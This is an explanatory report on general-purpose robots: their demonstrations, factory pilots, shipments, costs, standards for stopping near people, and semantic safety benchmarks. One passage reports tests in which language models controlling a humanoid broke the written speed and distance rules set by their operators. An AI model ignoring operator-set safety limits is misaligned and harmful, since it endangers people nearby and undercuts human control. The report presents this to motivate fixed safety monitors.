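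A demonstration can mislead through its choice of task, even without trickery. Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Robotics 2* gives screwing in a light bulb and tying knots as examples of delicate work that the model makes possible. In the company's own tests, the model screwed in the bulb 36% of the time and tied the rubbish bag 44% of the time. A viewer could not guess that the same hand unscrews the bulb reliably. After LIBERO-PRO, viewers also have reason to want to see somebody move the object, swap it for another or change the instruction before the robot starts. They would learn more from seeing the robot reach for the object's old position than from ten clean runs.

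### What people expected in 2025

Three outlooks from 2025 are specific enough to compare with what followed, although little more than a year has passed.

When Google DeepMind released version 1.5 in September 2025, it said robots could not yet learn skills by watching videos of people and had to become more dexterous, more reliable and safer before they could work among people, according to Inc. Russia. Learning from video advanced fastest, and within a year DYNA-2 was learning mainly from video of people. Dexterity improved too, but the July scores for five-fingered hands were mostly below 50%.

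Goldberg expected video to be of little use, which now looks wrong. Brooks expected humanoids to need decades to match human manual skill. Fifteen months is too short to test that prediction, but robots' trouble with the ziplock bag shows that their hands are still far less capable than human ones.

So far, the sceptics' predictions about where the data would come from have held up less well than their predictions about how hard hands are to use. DeepMind's statements about hands are hard to reconcile. In July 2026, Parada said the team was still working towards human-level dexterity, and Rao called true dexterity a distant goal. By November, the company's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, was advertising "human-level dexterity". Even if the new version had doubled each of July's low scores, its hands would still fail in one of every five attempts to seal a ziplock bag.

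## Robots at work in factories, warehouses and homes

When a robot fails in a factory, somebody has to notice the failure and clear it up, perhaps while a production line is stopped, whereas a failed attempt in a laboratory delays a researcher by a few minutes. A more skilful robot therefore sells only if it is also fast and cheap enough and doesn't take months to install. The customer and the maker also have to agree on who deals with failures.

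### What a success rate means over a shift

A robot that handles one part every 40 seconds makes 720 attempts in an eight-hour shift. About 14 of them fail at a success rate of 98%, and about 29 fail at 96%. The lower rate reduces output only slightly, from 706 good parts to 691, but it doubles the amount of help the robot needs.

If each failure takes two minutes to fix, the robot needs 29 minutes of someone's time per shift at a 98% success rate and 58 minutes at 96%. One person could tend 16 robots in the first case and eight in the second, assuming that failures never coincide. A skilled worker who takes 15 seconds per part handles 1,920 parts in a shift, so 16 of these robots do the work of six people and eight do the work of three.

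Longer jobs are much harder. A robot that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 20-step task in 67% of attempts (0.98²⁰). To complete it in 98% of attempts, the robot would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time. This is probably one reason nearly all the humanoids now at work pick something up, carry it a short way and put it down.

### How many there are, and where they go

The market research firm IDC counted about 18,500 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025, according to *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026). City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports about 18,000 Chinese shipments that year and expects 62,500 in 2026, though its 2025 figure seems to be worldwide. Chinese manufacturers build about 95% of humanoids, so the worldwide total is close to Chinese production, but many of the robots go abroad. *Humanoid robot production surges*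 (Wang, 2026), based on research by the firm Interact Analysis, estimates that customers in China received about 75% of them in 2025.

IDC counted close to 25,000 humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026, up 432% from a year earlier. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the figure at just over 22,000. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* cites a count of 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global. By all three counts, shipments at least tripled in a year.

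Most of these robots do no productive work. In 2025, the largest share went to entertainment and commercial performances, according to IDC data reported by CGTN (2026). In the first half of 2026, about 70% went to research laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. The other 30% went into real-world work, up from 16% in 2025. That would be about 7,500 robots in six months, compared with 3,000 in all of 2025.

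Counterpoint Research attributes 13% of its total to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, together only about 4,000 robots. Adding the 19% it attributes to service and guidance, which includes work in unstaffed pharmacies, brings the count to about 8,100, close to IDC's figure. Interact Analysis is stricter, counting only about 10% of 2025's production as in real-world applications. The IFR's count of 7,000 professional and industrial humanoids for that year must use a much broader definition.

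By IDC's count, then, factories installed about 200 ordinary industrial robots in 2025 for every humanoid that went to a real job.

### Mercedes-Benz: sorting brackets

In Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, Apollo 2 robots running Gemini Robotics 2.5 took loose metal brackets out of bulk containers and laid them on trays in the order assembly workers needed them for each car. This task, called kitting, is dull and tiring for people and awkward for conventional machines, because the parts are jumbled and every car needs a different set.

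The robots succeeded 96% of the time on working production lines. According to Infobae, Jeff Cardenas, the head of Apptronik, said the models improved a lot in a few weeks of additional training and lost very little performance when they moved into the factory. The small loss is a good sign, because many laboratory policies have failed when their surroundings changed.

The meaning of the 96% success rate depends on what counts as one attempt. If it is the rate per bracket, the robot fills about 66% of ten-bracket trays without an error. If it is the rate per tray, the robot places about 99.6% of brackets correctly, but even then about one tray in 25 needs correcting. *Mercedes-Benz Aktie*, an article on the German investor site AktienCheck, calls 96% strong for a robot that perceives its own surroundings but too low for series production, because either a person has to rework the failures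 or the line stalls. It adds that Google DeepMind published no number of robots, costs or timetable for regular use. The trial was a pilot, and Mercedes-Benz has not said that it will keep the robots.

### BMW: feeding the welding machines

BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, ran a longer trial in 2025 with Figure 02, a humanoid from the American company Figure AI. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them in a fixture, where ordinary six-axis robots welded them. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* sets out three targets:

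- a full cycle in 84 seconds, with 37 seconds for loading;
- all three parts correctly placed in more than 99% of cycles per shift;
- no occasion in a shift when a person had to pause or reset the robot.

According to BMW Group, the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours over ten months and helped to build more than 30,000 cars. At three parts a cycle, that is about 30,000 cycles, or one per car. The cycles averaged 150 seconds each, while the requirement was 84 seconds. The robot may not have been slow, since the average includes any time it spent waiting for the line or stopped after a fault. BMW also describes ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, which would total more than 2,000 hours over ten months, so it seems the robot either ran for part of each shift or began full shifts late in the trial.

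BMW Group calls the pilot successful but doesn't give a success rate or the number of interventions. It found that movements trained in the laboratory transferred to stable shift work faster than expected. *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026), an overview in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that Figure 02 tended to overheat and that its tightly packed forearms were hard to repair.

Figure has since retired that model. Its successor, Figure 03, arrived at Spartanburg in June 2026 to do a different job. It sorts mixed components onto a trolley in the order of assembly, much as Apollo 2 does at Mercedes-Benz. Each robot works four to five hours on a charge before a second takes over, so one continuously staffed position needs two robots. BMW told Automotive Logistics (*Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*) that it is still validating this use and is not naming target quantities.

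### ZhaoFeng: loading bearings

ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel-hub bearings, has adapted 15 Kuavo humanoids, built by Leju Robotics, to 15 workstations, where they load and unload more than ten types of part. City News Service reports a success rate above 98%. The robots take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker and as little as 10 for a fixed robot arm.

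At first the robots couldn't hold the parts steadily. Fixing this took about 15,000 practice grasps and repeated changes to grip force and software. Oil stains, people walking past and changing light then caused failures that hadn't occurred in the laboratory. Simulation got the model to a score of 30 to 60, on an unspecified scale, and recordings from a training centre got it to about 80. Only data from the production line took the success rate above 98%. There is little evidence on how much data from working robots improves their training, but this case supports the idea that it is valuable, at least for the job they are already doing.

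After a year, the robots had together handled more than 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours. At 40 seconds each, 60,000 parts take 667 hours. One skilled worker, at 15 seconds a part, could handle the same number in 250 hours, or about six weeks. The robots' success rate may be good enough for production, but they are still working at the volume of a trial.

### Speed and reliability elsewhere

How fast robots work compared with people varies widely by task. Staff at a robot training centre in Liuzhou, China, told Reuters in August 2026 that robots sorted boxes and packed food at about 20% of human speed, according to Vedomosti. But in May, a Figure robot placed 12,732 parcels barcode down on a conveyor in ten hours, while a person who stopped for lunch placed 12,924. Both averaged about 2.8 seconds per parcel. A Vedomosti reporter who watched the broadcast for five minutes saw the robot place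 two parcels wrongly. It would have handled about 106 parcels in that time, which suggests an error rate near 2%, though two errors are too few for a reliable estimate.

The best published reliability figure comes from the electronics manufacturer Longcheer's tablet factory in Nanchang. In June, robots from the Chinese maker Agibot performed 64,828 operations there during a 64-hour live broadcast, with a reported success rate of 99.99%, or about six failures. That is an average of one operation every 3.6 seconds across the line. China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) mentions eight robots on the line, so each would have averaged about 28 seconds per operation.

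At one failure in 10,000, the robot in the opening example would fail about once in 14 shifts. That rate comes from loading, unloading and moving identical products in one place, so it doesn't carry over to jumbled brackets. It does show that robots using learned skills can be reliable enough for factory work when little varies.

### Price, installation and responsibility

IDC's revenue estimate for the first half of 2026 works out at about $29,600 per humanoid. That average is a poor guide to what a factory would pay, because small models for shows and research make up much of the market. A financial filing by the American company Agility Robotics gives prices for a working machine, its warehouse humanoid Digit. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, describes two options:

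| | Rent | Buy |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | $8,500 a month | $200,000 |
| Deployment fee | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| Software and maintenance | Included | $36,000 a year |
| Total over five years | $535,000 | $400,000 |

If the 16 robots in the earlier example cost as much to rent as Digit does, the annual bill would be $1.63 million, excluding deployment fees. They do the work of six people but need one person to look after them, so the cost would be $326,000 a year for each of the five jobs saved. Running them for three shifts a day would lower that to $109,000, before the cost of spare robots to cover charging. If the robots were instead bought for $29,600 each, and that price was spread over five years, a single shift would cost $19,000 a year per job saved, plus maintenance and installation. Doubling the robots' speed would halve any of these figures if they needed no more help than before.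 Cheaper hardware could therefore matter as much as better policies, if the cheaper robots can do the job.

Installation is a further expense. Agility charges employers about $500,000 for a programme to test Digit in their own operations, according to Sellers. Agibot needed about four months to get its first workstation running and one to two weeks for each copy. Copying a workstation is easier than teaching a robot a new job, but sometimes even that fails. Vedomosti, citing Reuters, describes a robot that had learned an operation at one workstation but could not do it at the next, where the equipment, layout and lighting were slightly different.

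Smaller companies often lack the engineers to plan such a project, according to Világgazdaság's *Már a kecskeméti Mercedes-gyárban is munkába álltak az ember alakú robotok* (2026). ABI Research counts integration and support engineers among the bottlenecks in robotics. Robots that need less adjustment would help these companies more than robots with a slightly higher success rate.

Renting also moves some of the risk to the supplier. Agility still owns and maintains a rented Digit, which presumably explains part of the extra $135,000 over five years. But a stopped production line can cost far more than the repair, and the customer and supplier have to settle in their contract who pays for the lost production.

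### Trials and orders

Announcements of a thousand robots or more usually describe what the parties hope to do if trials go well.

| Customer and robot maker | Done so far | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| GXO Logistics and Apptronik | Trials since 2024 | Up to 1,000 robots over four years, if trials from 2027 meet agreed targets |
| Schaeffler and Humanoid | Partnership since January 2026 | An estimated 1,000–2,000 robots by 2032, starting at two German sites |
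| Undisclosed customer and Agility | Order placed | 1,000 robots on a three-year contract, dependent on milestones |
| GXO Logistics and Agility | More than 100,000 containers moved at one warehouse | Two more warehouses in 2027 |

The first agreement covers picking, packing, sorting and moving cases, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Each use has to meet productivity and safety targets before the companies expand it. Deployment would begin in late 2027 at the earliest.

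The British company Humanoid plans to deploy up to 2,000 robots at plants run by Schaeffler, a German industrial supplier. The first phase, from December 2026 to June 2027, involves box handling at one site and near-full-scale tests at another. TimesLIVE's *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* reports that Schaeffler will also become the preferred source for more than half of the actuators, the parts that move the joints, in Humanoid's wheeled robots. That deal covers at least a million actuators, so Schaeffler has a reason to help the robots succeed that an ordinary customer would not have. Wang found that subsidies, strategic investments and supply-chain partnerships drove most real-world projects in 2025.

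Agility values its large order at more than $300 million, or about $100,000 per robot per year, in line with its rental price. According to GeekWire, the company acknowledges in its presentation that this is not current revenue. In 2025, Agility had net sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million.

Digit has a record of paid work, with more than 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites. At Schaeffler it moved about 25,000 containers with roughly 98% accuracy, so about 500 went wrong. Sellers notes that 100,000 containers is a small volume for a large distribution centre.

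Forecasters disagree about the future of humanoid robots. IDC expects more than 750,000 shipments a year by 2030. Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to have humanoids in production in manufacturing and supply chains through 2028, and Interact Analysis expects no commercial turning point until after 2032. These forecasts could all be right if most buyers continue to want humanoids for research and entertainment, but Counterpoint Research expects services and industry to become the main source of growth within five years.

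Supply may grow faster than useful work. Elon Musk told investors in October that it would take at least a year before Tesla was making 20,000 Optimus robots a week, more humanoids than the whole world shipped in all of 2025. American buyers have fewer options for now. In July 2026 the US communications regulator stopped authorising new models of foreign-made mobile robots, although makers can still sell models it had already authorised. In *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026), IDC does not expect American humanoid makers to reach mass production until the end of 2028.

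### Does the job need a humanoid?

The usual argument for giving robots a human shape is that factories, tools and shelves already fit people. A company can put a humanoid at an existing workstation without laying rails or replacing machines, and give it other work when demand changes. This should appeal most to smaller manufacturers that change products often. A conventional arm may need new engineering after a tool change, so workers at these companies still do much of the loading by hand. Some operations are also too rare to justify designing a special machine, but a general-purpose robot could spread its development cost over thousands of different jobs.

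Specialised machines are much better than humanoids at jobs that stay the same. ZhaoFeng's humanoids take three and a half to four times as long as the fastest fixed arms, and a welding cell is cheaper and more reliable than several humanoid welders. Replacing a worker with a humanoid also requires charging stations, maintenance space, wireless coverage and a connection to the factory's control system.

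Many customers are choosing robots with wheels instead of legs. BMW's pilot in Leipzig uses AEON, a humanoid on wheels. A wheeled Agibot robot has carried containers of components at Siemens's factory in Amberg since November, and Schaeffler's supply deal is also for wheeled robots. Legs add little on a flat floor, and a robot that walks can fall over. Much of this work doesn't require five-fingered hands either. In DeepMind's July tests, two-fingered grippers did far better, though on different tasks. Gartner expects purpose-built wheeled robots to outperform humanoids in busy warehouses for now.

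The strongest argument for humanoids is therefore versatility, but today's deployments hardly use it, because each robot typically does one task in one controlled area. Wang describes autonomy, an adequate return on investment and the ability to do many tasks as an "impossible triangle" because humanoids cannot yet achieve all three at once. A more informative trial would give the same robot a new job every few weeks and count the engineering hours needed for each change. If each change took few hours, a slow humanoid could still be worth buying. But the same software can run a pair of arms on a wheeled base, so better software doesn't by itself favour the human shape.

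### Robots in homes

Few home humanoids appear in the shipment data. In the first half of 2026, at most 3% of shipments, or about 660 robots, fell outside Counterpoint's categories for entertainment, research, services, manufacturing and warehousing. Some companion robots may be counted under entertainment. The Chinese maker UBTECH, for instance, has launched a home brand for companionship, education and entertainment, none of which requires a robot to do housework.

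Shipment counts also don't measure how much housework a robot does without a remote operator. To compare a home robot with a cleaner or a dishwasher, buyers would need to know how many hours it works between interventions, and on which chores. Without such figures for the models sold in 2026, there is no good basis for saying that they do housework unaided. The Next Web judged in July that robots of this kind were still far from ready for the home.

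The robots that work unaided in large numbers of homes are vacuum cleaners. In the United States, household cleaning robots account for nearly all the units in the robot types that IDC tracks in detail, and most of them are vacuum cleaners. These are low, wheeled machines that do one job, and they usually fail by getting stuck, for example under a sofa.

A general-purpose home robot would have to be far more reliable than that, because no technician is nearby and the objects are breakable. If it handled 20 dishes a day and got 98% right, it would mishandle 146 a year.

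## Preventing injury to people nearby

A failure rate that customers accept when a home robot handles dishes would be far too high for collisions between its heavy arm and people in the kitchen. Engineers therefore add safeguards that should work even when the robot's controller makes a mistake. Most of these safeguards were developed for factory machines and suit general-purpose robots less well, especially robots that walk.

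### Fences, stops and limits on force

The simplest safeguard is a fence. Where people need access, part of the fence can be replaced with a light curtain, a row of light beams. When something interrupts a beam, a safety controller stops the robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a test cell at Siemens with a curtain that responds in 11 milliseconds. After a stop, the robot stays still until somebody resets the system by hand. The cell also has an emergency stop button, but the safety standards treat such buttons as a supplement because they only help if someone sees the danger in time to press them.

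A robot that hands somebody a cup has to work near people, so keeping them out of its area isn't an option. The rules for collaborative robots, which share a space with people, allow four arrangements. The robot can stand still while a person is in its area, a person can guide the arm by hand, the robot can limit the force of any contact, or it can keep enough distance to stop in time. General-purpose robots depend mostly on the last two.

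Force limits vary by body part. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that the harm also depends on the robot's speed, moving mass and shape, and on whether the person can recoil. A push of 60 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres of padding exerts a pressure of 6 newtons per square centimetre. The same push through an edge with an area of one square centimetre exerts ten times that pressure. A person against a wall can't move away from the push.

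The usual limits apply to blunt contact, and sharp tools, clamping and heat need separate criteria. This distinction matters more for a general-purpose robot than for a factory arm with one permanent tool, because a speed that is safe for an empty, padded gripper may be dangerous a minute later, when the gripper holds a knife.

Smooth shapes, light arms and flexible joints reduce the harm from a collision even if the software fails completely. But a robot needs enough strength to lift a full pot, so developers can't make it harmless through mechanical design alone.

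### How much distance a robot needs

Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops when a person comes too close. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula for the minimum distance from ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for collaborative robots:

S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Zᵣ

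- Sₕ is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped.
- Sᵣ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- Sₛ is how far it moves while braking.
- C is how far a hand or other body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Zᵣ allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

If nothing measures the person's speed, the calculation assumes 1.6 metres a second, a brisk walk. Suppose the robot is moving towards the person at 1.0 metre a second and takes 0.3 seconds to brake evenly. Its average speed while braking is then half a metre a second. The distance depends heavily on its reaction time, which runs from the person's appearance to the start of braking:

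| Contribution | 0.1 s reaction | 0.4 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Person, at 1.6 m/s until the robot stops | 0.64 m | 1.12 m |
| Robot before braking | 0.10 m | 0.40 m |
| Robot while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Total before margins | 0.89 m | 1.67 m |

Every extra tenth of a second adds 26 cm to the required distance, because the person and the robot are still approaching each other at full speed. The last three terms of the formula add margins to the 1.7 metres. In a kitchen 3 metres wide, a robot that needs this much space would have to slow down or stop almost every time someone came in.

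The reaction time used also has to be the worst case. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) measured reaction times for neural networks that detect people in camera images. They flashed a light bulb and timed how long the robot took to slow down. The delay was longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken a picture, because most of the processing then had to run twice. A network that takes 0.1 seconds per image can therefore have a reaction time of about 0.2 seconds, plus the time to send the command.

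### Why a separate controller does the stopping

The robot in *RL Token* can move for 0.4 seconds before its large network processes new images, so it would belong in the right-hand column even if computing took no time. GPT-6 Astra took eight seconds to decide to turn off a burner. With that reaction time, the formula gives a distance of more than 21 metres.

A faster language model could still break the rules. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) reports text-based tests in which four language models controlled a humanoid's skills. The models received written rules, such as to move at no more than 30% of full speed when a person was within a metre and not to move when a person was within half a metre. In sessions of 100 commands, GPT-4o-mini broke the rules up to 13 times, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so rarely or never.

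Shortening the conversation history reduced other behavioural problems in all three models by 42–57%, but nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's violations, from 3.8 to 7.2 per session. These models are small and now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The comparison with ordinary software still holds, since a few lines of code can enforce a half-metre limit every time. Bajrami and colleagues would leave such limits to fixed monitors and use language models for rules that are hard to program, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first.

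Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, built a controller of the fast kind for a robot arm. Five hundred times a second, it calculates how close the arm and the person would get if the arm began an emergency stop. Subtracting the required minimum distance gives a margin h. The controller then permits only movements that satisfy

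dh/dt ≥ −γh

so the margin can shrink quickly while it is large but not at all once it reaches zero. With their value of about 9.65 per second for γ, a margin of 50 cm may shrink at up to 4.8 metres a second, and a margin of 5 cm at up to 48 cm a second. If no movement satisfies the rule, the arm brakes as hard as its motors allow.

Caution greatly reduces how much work a robot arm gets done. In a simulation lasting 15,000 seconds, a standard separation rule slowed the arm to 15% of its planned speed on average, and the arm completed only 41 rounds of its task. With one of the new controllers, the arm could swerve around the person and completed 994 rounds, but it strayed far from the planned path, where it might hit something else. A second version limited how far the arm could stray, which cut the average path error by 63% in simulation and by about half on a real arm.

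Even a fast controller can't react to a person its sensors can't detect, such as someone behind a cupboard door, and its predictions fail if somebody suddenly changes direction. Pagliarani and colleagues add that a safety filter can run out of safe options when the planner keeps proposing unsafe movements, so the policy itself should learn to keep away from people. The separate controller would then have to step in less often and less abruptly.

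### When nobody can list the movements in advance

Engineers usually check a conventional robot's forces and pressures at particular positions and speeds before installation. They often apply the speed limit for the most dangerous point everywhere. This works because the arm repeats known movements with known tools.

When a learned policy controls a robot arm, a new cup or a changed instruction can send the arm along a path that nobody tested. Engineers can still plan for the worst case, in which the arm might reach any point within its range at full speed while holding the most dangerous object it can hold. But to be safe in that case, the arm may have to be limited to a speed too slow to be useful.

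The alternative is to check each movement just before the robot makes it. For contact force, Pagliarani and colleagues define the margin as

ρ = 1 − F/F_max

where F is the contact force and F_max is the limit for that person and situation. If the limit is 100 newtons and the predicted force is 80, the margin is 0.2. Since predictions can be wrong, the robot should use a pessimistic estimate, one that the true margin falls below in no more than, say, 1% of validation trials. It should act only if even that estimate is positive, and otherwise fall back on something simpler, such as stopping.

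At 1%, a robot that makes 1,000 such decisions a day would do worse than its estimate on about ten of them, though not every shortfall would exceed the force limit. The estimate may also be badly wrong in situations the trials didn't include, such as a toddler on the floor.

A software update could also change how close the arm passes to someone's face, much as extra practice made a simulated robot worse with wine bottles. A top speed fixed outside the policy would still apply after the update. If a humanoid uses its balancing software to stop, updating that software can change how long it takes to stop, and therefore the safe distance.

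### Robots that fall when the power goes off

The usual way to make a dangerous machine safe is to cut its power. An industrial arm then stops and stays in place. Ding and colleagues cite an emergency stop system that works this way, with an estimated 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour across all its parts, or one in about 136 million hours. Its last part is a pair of switches that disconnect the motors.

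A walking humanoid falls over if someone cuts its power. Suppose it weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass drops 60 cm. The fall releases about 350 joules, 70 times the energy of a 10 kg arm moving at one metre a second. The humanoid therefore has to stop while keeping its motors on and its balance intact, which is harder in several ways:

- Stopping too abruptly can itself make the robot fall.
- If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to put that foot down first.
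- After stopping, it needs working sensors, motors and software to stay upright.

The Siemens team tested this with a Unitree G1 in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres. The robot took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop, and detection and communication brought the worst case to about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.76 metres in that time, more than the width of the cell. If the robot is walking towards the person, the separation between them has to be greater still. The 1.1-second figure applies only if the wireless stop command arrives normally. If it doesn't, the robot may wait up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost, which would bring the total to nearly 1.3 seconds.

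Ding and colleagues interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable standstill within 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%. In the conventional system, every component has an estimated failure rate per hour. Nobody has such an estimate for the humanoid's balancing software, and the robot's onboard computer isn't certified for safety functions. The team therefore doesn't claim that the complete system meets the standard, although the light curtain and safety controller could.

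One proposed improvement is a neural network that predicts whether the robot can still stop without falling and intervenes before it no longer can. This should prevent some falls, but the network outputs a probability, which isn't the kind of evidence certification requires. For now, Ding and colleagues recommend limiting the robot's walking speed and physically protecting people from a falling robot. A wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids most of the problem, which is another reason to prefer one in factories with flat floors.

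### Gemini Robotics near people

Google DeepMind has trained its models to notice people as well as objects. Hansen and Xu report that the planner Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it continue only once the area was clear. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the company's description of an earlier version, warns that that version's stopping feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and makes customers responsible for using the models and any equipment safely.

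Gemini Robotics 2.5 is meant to steer around hazards in real time so that it can keep working. NDTV's *Google Teaches Household Robots To Keep Children And Pets Safe* reports that this raised safe task completion by 33% around obstacles and by 43% around people in DeepMind's evaluations. The article doesn't give the starting rates, the number of trials or a definition of "safe", and the 43% could be a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If the robot had previously completed half its tasks safely near people, a relative gain would bring the rate to about 72%, while a percentage-point gain would bring it to 93%.

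A buyer couldn't learn from either figure how often the robot touches someone. A robot that freezes whenever a person approaches is safe but doesn't finish its tasks, so finding a way around people could raise its score without preventing any collisions. The improvement probably makes robots more useful in shared rooms. The number of contacts per hour and the force of the hardest contact would matter more for safety.

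### The rules in December 2026

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which has one part for the robot and one for its installation. New versions replaced those of 2011 in February 2025, as IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots* reports. They incorporate ISO/TS 15066, including its rules on force and distance.

A walking robot in a factory falls between the existing standards. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, while the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that have to balance. ISO 13482, which covers household and other service robots, doesn't apply to industrial settings. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill the gap:

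| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Published in February 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Household and other service robots | Published |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft as of June 2026 |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft as of January 2026 |
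| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the European Union | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

Work on the balancing-robot standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. On that schedule, the standard would be ready in mid-2028, after some of the large humanoid deployments described earlier are due to start. A second part, on installing these robots, will follow.

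According to ISO, the draft does not cover homes, loads such as acids and molten metal, or robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. A humanoid that a person steers remotely would therefore need other rules, even if it is the same model as one that walks by itself.

Authorities use standards to judge whether a company took enough care, although standards are not laws. In the United States, the workplace safety agency OSHA has no regulation specific to robots. According to AIplusInfo's *Introduction to Robot Safety Standards*, after a robot incident OSHA relies on a general rule about guarding machines and on employers' general duty to keep workplaces safe, and it recognises ISO 10218 as a consensus standard.

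The EU Machinery Regulation, which is binding, replaces a 2006 directive and introduces a high-risk category for machinery that uses AI for safety functions. This may give manufacturers another reason to leave stopping the robot to a conventional controller, since a control policy that only does the task is easier to separate from the safety function. Chinese companies, which build most of the world's humanoids, will have to comply for the robots they sell in Europe.

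Perlo, Robev and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, argue that existing robot rules fit autonomous systems badly, because a test before sale is a weaker guide to the behavior of a machine that keeps learning. They also found that the EU's Machinery Regulation and AI Act overlap in confusing ways. Their proposals include mandatory testing and certification and clearer rules on who is liable for harm.

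Robot safety is harder to regulate and engineer in homes than in factories, which can train their staff and keep visitors out. A household includes children and guests who haven't read the manual, and nobody there will remeasure the robot's stopping distance after a software update.

### Injuries and the Figure AI lawsuit

Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries increased after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. They give no injury rates, and the increase could come from faster work, more robots or worse control, so it doesn't measure the danger of the learned policies described here.

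Laboratory tests have produced some near misses, such as when a language model steered a robot dog towards a glass door. But few humanoids do real jobs yet, so even a complete list of their accidents would be little help in estimating the risk they would pose to people in a crowded kitchen.

The best-known complaint about humanoid safety comes from Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure AI. *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025) reports that he sued the company for wrongful termination on 21 November 2025. In the lawsuit, he alleges that he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the robots could fracture a human skull. He also alleges that the company fired him in September, days after he made his "most direct and documented safety complaints" (Newsio, 2025, *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*).

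The complaint describes impact tests on the F.02, the model used at BMW's plant, that reportedly produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull. It also says that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a stainless-steel refrigerator door. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that the gash was three-quarters of an inch deep, while other press reports say a quarter of an inch. Figure has called the allegations false and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance.

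These are claims in a lawsuit, not findings by a court or safety agency. Even if the force measurements are correct, they don't show how dangerous the robot was in use. Many industrial arms are strong enough to kill someone, and factories manage that risk with fences and monitored stops. To judge the F.02, an investigator would need to know how fast it was moving in the tests, what part of it struck the sensor, and what would have stopped or slowed it if a person had been there. The court may never rule on any of this, because the case is mainly about why Figure dismissed its safety engineer.

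## Recognising and refusing harmful actions

Semantic safety means avoiding actions that are harmful because of what the objects, people and instructions mean. Such actions include handing a baby a knife, pouring bleach into a drinking glass and dropping a wallet into a bin. A robot can do all of these slowly, gently and without touching anyone, so a limit on speed or force wouldn't prevent them. The movements are the same as for handing over a toy, pouring water or throwing away an empty packet.

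Avoiding harmful actions takes general knowledge, which language models have a lot of. Developers therefore usually leave it to the language model that plans the robot's actions, or to another language model, to judge whether an action is harmful. Most tests check whether that model gives the right answer, and fewer check what the robot's arm then does.

### Questions drawn from hospital reports

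The best-known tests are Google DeepMind's ASIMOV series, named after the science-fiction writer whose robots obeyed three laws. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced the original in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They used text and image generators to turn pictures of real scenes and hospital reports of human injuries into about 500,000 situations, with 3 million instructions in total. Hospital reports are a good source because they record real accidents, including dull ones that a researcher might not think of.

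The model receives a situation and a possible instruction, and has to judge whether following the instruction would be acceptable. Its score is the share of its answers that agree with human judgement, so it can lose points by forbidding something harmless as well as by approving something dangerous.

### Written rules for robots

The same researchers tested robot constitutions, which are lists of rules in ordinary language that a model has to apply when it judges an action. People can write these rules, but Sermanet and colleagues had a model generate them from the situations in their data:

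1. *Generate.* The model considers a risky situation and writes a rule that would prevent the harm. A scene with a toddler and a bread knife might produce "never hand anyone a sharp object".
2. *Amend.* The model looks for cases in which the rule gives the wrong answer, and rewrites it. The knife rule would stop a robot from helping a cook, so the amended version might allow handing a knife, handle first, to an adult who asked for it.
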